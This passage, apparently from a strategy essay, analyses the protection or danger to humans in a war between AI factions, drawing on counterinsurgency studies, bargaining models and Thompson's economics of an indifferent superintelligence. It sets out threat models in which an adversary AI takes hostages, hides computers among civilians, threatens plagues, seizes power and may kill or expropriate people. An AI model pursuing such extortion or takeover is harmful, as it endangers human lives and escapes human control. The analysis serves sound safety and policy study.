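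A faction that values all human life must also consider the bystanders a rescue might kill. Israel freed four hostages in a raid on the Nuseirat refugee camp in June 2024, and Gaza's health ministry said the operation killed 274 Palestinians. Even if the true number was much lower, the raid probably killed far more people than it directly saved. A faction that cared equally about everyone could justify such a raid only if it prevented enough harm later.

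### Defending against a plague

Defences against disease make it easier to refuse a threat because they reduce the harm if the adversary carries it out. In the earlier example, 30% of people survived if the adversary released its plague. Suppose masks, clean indoor air, early detection and fast vaccine production raised that to 70%. With a 40% chance of release, refusing would give each person an 82% chance of survival instead of 66%.

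If the adversary were 80% likely to keep its word, the defences would raise the chance of release above which surrendering is better than refusing from 20% to 60%. For a small demand, such as a shipment of chips, they would raise that threshold from about 8% to 25%.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that biological attacks strongly favour the attacker, so this much protection may be hard to achieve. The paper also describes a cheaper precaution that companies already take, checking orders for synthetic DNA and refusing those that match known pathogens. This could stop a group that has to buy its materials, but it could not stop an AI faction with its own laboratory or detect an unknown pathogen.

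Some of these measures are easy to live with. Cleaner air would prevent ordinary illness even if nobody released a plague. Quarantine is a much greater burden, though for most people it would be temporary and less drastic than Christiano's idea of storing people for later revival.

### Keeping data centres away from people

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres in remote areas, and a caring faction can do this without waiting for anyone else. It loses no protection by moving its data centres, because human shields wouldn't protect them from an indifferent adversary. Its only costs are land, power lines and staff willing to live nearby.

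Keeping the adversary's computers out of cities is more important, and it has to happen before a war. The paper proposes tracking AI chips, inspecting data centres, and perhaps using AI inspectors that report whether a site follows the rules without revealing its secrets. Rivals could use the same methods to notice a large stock of chips moving into a crowded district and object before the chips are installed.

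The paper also opposes states burying their data centres, because that would protect the centres from sabotage, and it favours formal agreements against fortifying them. States would have to keep their most valuable computers exposed to attack and far from people. An adversary that expected a war would have reason to refuse both conditions, but its refusal would warn other states of what it might be planning while they could still restrict its supply of chips without endangering anyone.

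## When caring about people strengthens a faction

Evacuating and sheltering people takes resources that an indifferent adversary can put into winning, and holding fire to spare them gives up chances to attack. A faction that values human life may make up for some of these losses if people help it in return, or if its record of restraint makes others believe its promises. Most of the evidence comes from wars in which both sides needed people in order to fight, so it may not apply to a war against machines.

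### Information from civilians

In a guerrilla war, the stronger army's hardest task is often finding its enemy, and local people may know where that enemy is. If they tell the army less after it hurts them and more after its enemy does, the army should face more attacks after it kills civilians.

*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) tested this in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro compiled weekly counts of insurgent attacks on military and government forces, and of civilians killed by each side in the fighting, for each of the country's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. Both sides kill more civilians where the fighting is heaviest, so they compared weeks in which districts had similar recent histories of attacks. They reasoned that among such weeks, whether a stray bullet or shrapnel hits someone is largely luck.

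For each additional civilian that the American-led Coalition killed, insurgents made about 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. A typical incident killed two civilians, so an average district of 277,000 people could expect about 0.9 extra attacks. The increase lasted two to five weeks. Attacks fell slightly after insurgents killed civilians, but in this comparison the fall could have been due to chance.

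The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Condra and Shapiro also ran a regression relating changes in attacks to changes in deaths the week before. The estimated effect of each killing by the Coalition was 0.0027 attacks per 100,000, about a sixtieth of the other estimate, though the fall in attacks after killings by insurgents was clearer. The effects appeared mainly in towns and ethnically mixed districts. Both reactions appeared for shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours may see being prepared, but not for rocket or suicide attacks. This suggests that information from civilians was responsible.

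Later studies looked at the tips civilians gave. Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, used declassified records from Iraq and found that Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents did. Wright, Condra and colleagues (2025), in *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, studied Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014 and also examined what soldiers achieved with the tips. In an average district, one more insurgent attack that hurt civilians about every three weeks raised the number of tips by 12%. That is only about one extra tip for every five or six such attacks, but a comparable increase in tips about roadside bombs led soldiers to find and clear 11% more bombs.

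Wright and colleagues could not get records of civilians harmed by government forces, so they used a survey of 86,524 Afghans. People who thought the government did too little to avoid hurting civilians were about 9 percentage points less likely to say they would very probably report a roadside bomb, while people who thought this of the insurgents were 11 points more likely.

Not every war fits this pattern. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found that civilian deaths in Afghanistan led to more violence in the long run but not the short run, which points to recruitment rather than information from civilians. It found no similar reaction in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro also cite Jason Lyall's finding that random artillery fire on villages in Chechnya reduced later insurgent attacks from those villages. An army willing to terrorise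 civilians may therefore not need their goodwill.

In a war between AI factions, civilians' information would be most useful if the adversary hid its computers among them. Residents of a city might notice new power lines, night-time deliveries or a constant hum from a basement. But their tips could only help a faction locate the computers, and it might still be unable to strike without killing the residents who helped. The adversary's own technicians could do more, since they could cut the power or let someone in, but the faction loses their help as robots replace them.

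For a faction to gain support by sparing civilians, people also need to know who hurt them. Wright and colleagues found no discernible increase in tips after insurgents harmed civilians with mortars or rockets, probably because it was hard to see who had fired. An adversary might turn people against the caring faction by spreading a disease of uncertain origin or faking video of that faction's missiles hitting a school.

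Treating prisoners well may also encourage enemy soldiers to surrender. In the spring of 1945, many German soldiers fled west to surrender to the Americans and British instead of the Soviet army, and Germany's last government delayed its final surrender partly to give them time. These soldiers expected better treatment in the west, but they also feared revenge for what Germany had done in the Soviet Union. It is therefore hard to tell how much each army's treatment of prisoners mattered.

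An AI that commands drones might surrender if it believed the winner would preserve a copy of it and perhaps run it again, but decent food for prisoners gives drones no reason to surrender. A faction can value every human life and still have no wish to preserve an enemy AI. To encourage this kind of surrender, it would need to care about AIs as well or have a record of keeping its promises to them.

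### Promises from a stronger side

Such a record matters most to a faction that is about to become much more powerful than its rivals, because those rivals may attack while they still can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could avoid such an attack if it were on course to build far more capable AI than anyone else. They suggest convincing other countries that the United States would not threaten their survival even if it could.

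Suppose a rival can expect 30 units from attacking now. If it waits, it gets 60 if it survives and nothing if the other side destroys it. If the rival is certain that the other side will become able to destroy it, it should wait only if it sees at least a 50% chance of being spared. If it thinks there is a 75% chance that the other side will gain that ability, a 33% chance of being spared is enough. If it puts the chance of the other side gaining that ability at 50%, it loses nothing by waiting, even if it is sure it would not be spared. Patell and Guest argue, without numbers, that complete reassurance may be impossible but that a rival unsure about the danger may need only a little.

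A country with a reputation for restraint is easier to believe and has more to lose by breaking its word. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment suggesting that the prospect of public disapproval can make an assurance credible. They doubt that this would be enough for a country with overwhelming power, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may no longer be able to punish the country. Good behaviour that only costs money also proves little, because an aggressive state would pay for it if that kept its rivals quiet until it was strong enough to attack them.

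Intentions can also change. A government that sincerely promises restraint today may lose an election or come to want more power. An AI's values might be more stable, and Patell and Guest discuss building AI systems that would refuse to help destroy another country. Rivals would have to check that the systems really would refuse, that there were no secret systems, and that each system would pass the refusal on to its successors. Patell and Guest consider all this very difficult, and warn that a method for permanently fixing an AI's values could also fix bad ones.

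A faction that values human life can more credibly promise not to kill its enemy's people, because it counts their deaths as a loss and so has less to gain from killing them, however strong it becomes. If the enemy is a government, that may be most of the reassurance it wants. The promise is of little use to an enemy AI that doesn't care about people. Such an AI would need assurance that the faction will leave its computers running, and a faction that values human life has good reason to switch off an AI that has been threatening to release a plague. The faction could still offer to spare the AI, but the offer's credibility would depend on the faction's reputation for honesty.

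### Anger and retaliation

Concern for people may also make a faction's threats of retaliation more believable. Once an adversary has killed its hostages, punishing it will not bring them back, so a purely calculating faction might prefer to make peace, but a grieving one might retaliate anyway.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, model anger as a response to disappointed expectations. In one version of their game, the first player can share $20 by keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the second player, or grab $17 and leave $3. If the first player grabs, the second can accept the $3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. If θ is the player's sensitivity to anger, punishing is worthwhile when

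θ × 10 × 17 > 3

where 17 is what the first player would lose and 3 is what the second player gives up. Someone who had expected the grab feels no frustration and takes the $3. A threat can therefore make itself credible. If both players believe it will work, the second player expects the larger share and will be angry enough to punish if it doesn't arrive.

The researchers tested the theory on 294 people, who each played 20 rounds with changing partners and varying amounts of money. First players shared 58% of the time when second players could send messages and 41% when they couldn't. In the simplest version of the game, first players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after other messages. When first players grabbed anyway, second players punished them 43% of the time if they had made a threat and 18% if they had sent another message.

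Players chose whether to threaten, so those who already meant to punish may have made more threats. The overall rate of punishment stayed at 30% when messages were allowed. Anger also led to less punishment when punishing cost more. In the simplest version without messages, second players punished 65% of grabs when it cost them $1 but only 8% when it cost them $5.

These players were angry about losing their own money, so the experiment doesn't show that people who care about others retaliate more. A selfish faction might be just as angry about losing its chips. Concern for human life gives a faction another reason for anger, which helps if its enemy would otherwise expect it not to retaliate for a massacre. But the faction's AI may not feel anything like anger. If engineers gave it the same tendency to retaliate, an adversary with a stolen copy could use that copy to look for the most harm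 it could do without provoking a response.

Anger also adds little when retaliating would protect the survivors, because the threat to retaliate is then believable without it. Anger matters more when the adversary has disarmed or offered generous terms since the killings. In those cases, retaliating may lead to more deaths, including among people living under the adversary's rule.

### Allies who value the same people

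Other factions may value the same people and help protect them. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann applies the argument for mutual defence to agents who share a value, but warns that spreading a value also makes extortionists more likely to target it.

By Nash's formula, an ally makes people safer only if it can hurt the adversary more than the deaths would hurt the ally. In the earlier bargain, A would give up 40 units to prevent the deaths and B would lose 4 by killing, so the threat gained B 18 units. If A could also retaliate and make B lose another 30 units, B's gain would fall to 3. If four such factions bargained together, they would lose 160 units from the deaths, while B would lose 124 by killing, including all four retaliations. B's gain would return to 18. If each faction's retaliation instead made B lose 50 units, threatening one of them would already be unprofitable,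 and threatening all four would be much worse for B.

This protection doesn't depend on people being useful in war, and it works against any machine that has something to lose. The allies don't need to care about people. Baumann points out that disapproval of extortion in general protects values that few others hold. An AI that cares only about its own factories might help punish a hostage-taker because its factories could be the next target. The adversary could discourage such allies by promising to threaten nothing except people.

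### Would people be safer if nobody valued them?

An adversary has no reason to kidnap people whom nobody values, or to place its computers beneath their homes for protection. But it also has no reason to keep them alive unless it has some other use for them.

Writers disagree about whether an AI that seized power would kill people. It might kill them while taking over, to stop them from launching missiles or building a rival AI. It might later make the planet uninhabitable with its factories and power stations, without intending any harm. Hopeful writers argue that once it had won, keeping people alive would use only a minute fraction of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even slight concern for people, or payment from someone else who cared about them, might then be enough to save them. Sceptics reply that this fraction is still an enormous amount, and that an AI with only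 a slight preference for keeping people alive might always find something it wanted more.

A caring faction could promise chips, territory or peace in return for people's lives, provided the adversary hadn't already defeated it. During the war, though, killing people might help the adversary win, and in that case the faction would have to offer more than victory was worth to the adversary.

People may also have something to offer on their own behalf. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong for anyone to punish. It can either take everything people produce or tax them and leave enough for them to keep producing. Suppose it gets S in the first year by taking everything and only s in each later year, because people then produce less. Taxing them brings in T every year. If δ is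 how much a gain next year matters to the AI compared with the same gain now, it prefers taxation when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, δ must be at least 0.5. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, but an AI at war has less reason to be patient. If it gives next year 95% of this year's weight but has only a 50% chance of surviving until then, its effective δ is 0.475, below the threshold, so it takes everything.

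Rival AIs can improve people's position. Thompson finds that a patient AI will take less from people to keep them from moving to a rival that takes less. A caring faction that welcomed refugees would be such a rival, at least until the adversary stopped people from leaving. Thompson also suggests that people facing an AI with only one chance to rob them could produce only what they need to live on until the AI paid them in advance. That seems optimistic if the AI is willing to shoot people who won't work.

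The harder case is an AI that no longer needs human workers. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at everything might leave some tasks to them, because its own computing time would be more valuable elsewhere. But if the AI could earn more by giving people's land and energy to robots, a more patient AI would be worse for people, because it would be more willing to pay now for later gains from replacing them. Thompson suggests that people could pay an AI that doesn't rely on their labour or resources not to harm them. People may have little that such an AI wants, but a faction that cares about them and controls its own computers has more to trade.

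This comparison uses invented numbers to show how the two effects might balance. It assumes that 20% of people die in the fighting if neither side values them, and 30% die if one side does, because the other side uses them as shields and hostages and carries out some of its threats. After the war, half of the survivors stay alive if the winner is indifferent to them and has no use for them, and 95% stay alive if the winner cares about them or needs workers. In a standoff, the adversary keeps holding hostages, and 85% of the survivors stay alive.

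| Situation | Survive the fighting | Survivors who live afterwards | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody values or needs them | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| A caring faction fights and loses | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| A caring faction has an even chance of winning | 70% | 72.5% | 51% |
| A caring faction fights to a standoff | 70% | 85% | 59.5% |
| Nobody values them, but the winner needs workers | 80% | 95% | 76% |
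| A caring faction fights, and an indifferent winner would need workers | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |

On these numbers, a faction that values people makes them safer if it has more than about a 16% chance of winning and an indifferent winner would have no use for them. If an indifferent winner would still need human workers, the caring faction's concern mainly makes people targets. So as machines replace human workers, people have more to gain from being valued, even though they can do less to help the faction that values them.

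The result depends heavily on the assumption that more people die in the fighting when one side cares about them. Two indifferent factions might bomb each other's cities freely, or release plagues instead of threatening to, since the threat wouldn't sway the other side. If that killed 40% of people instead of 20%, overall survival without a caring faction would fall from 40% to 30%, and people would be better off with a caring faction even if it was certain to lose. Evacuations and vaccines could also reduce the deaths that hostage-taking causes. However, the survival figures leave out how people live, so someone held hostage for decades counts the same as someone who goes home.

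In the second row, people lose their protection when the faction that values them loses the war. Once nobody is left to give anything for hostages, their captor gains nothing by keeping them alive. A faction that expected to lose could try to arrange for ransom to continue after its defeat. It might leave chips or information with a neutral party, which would hand some over to the victor each year as long as the people were still alive. The neutral party would have to be strong enough to stop the victor from seizing the ransom.
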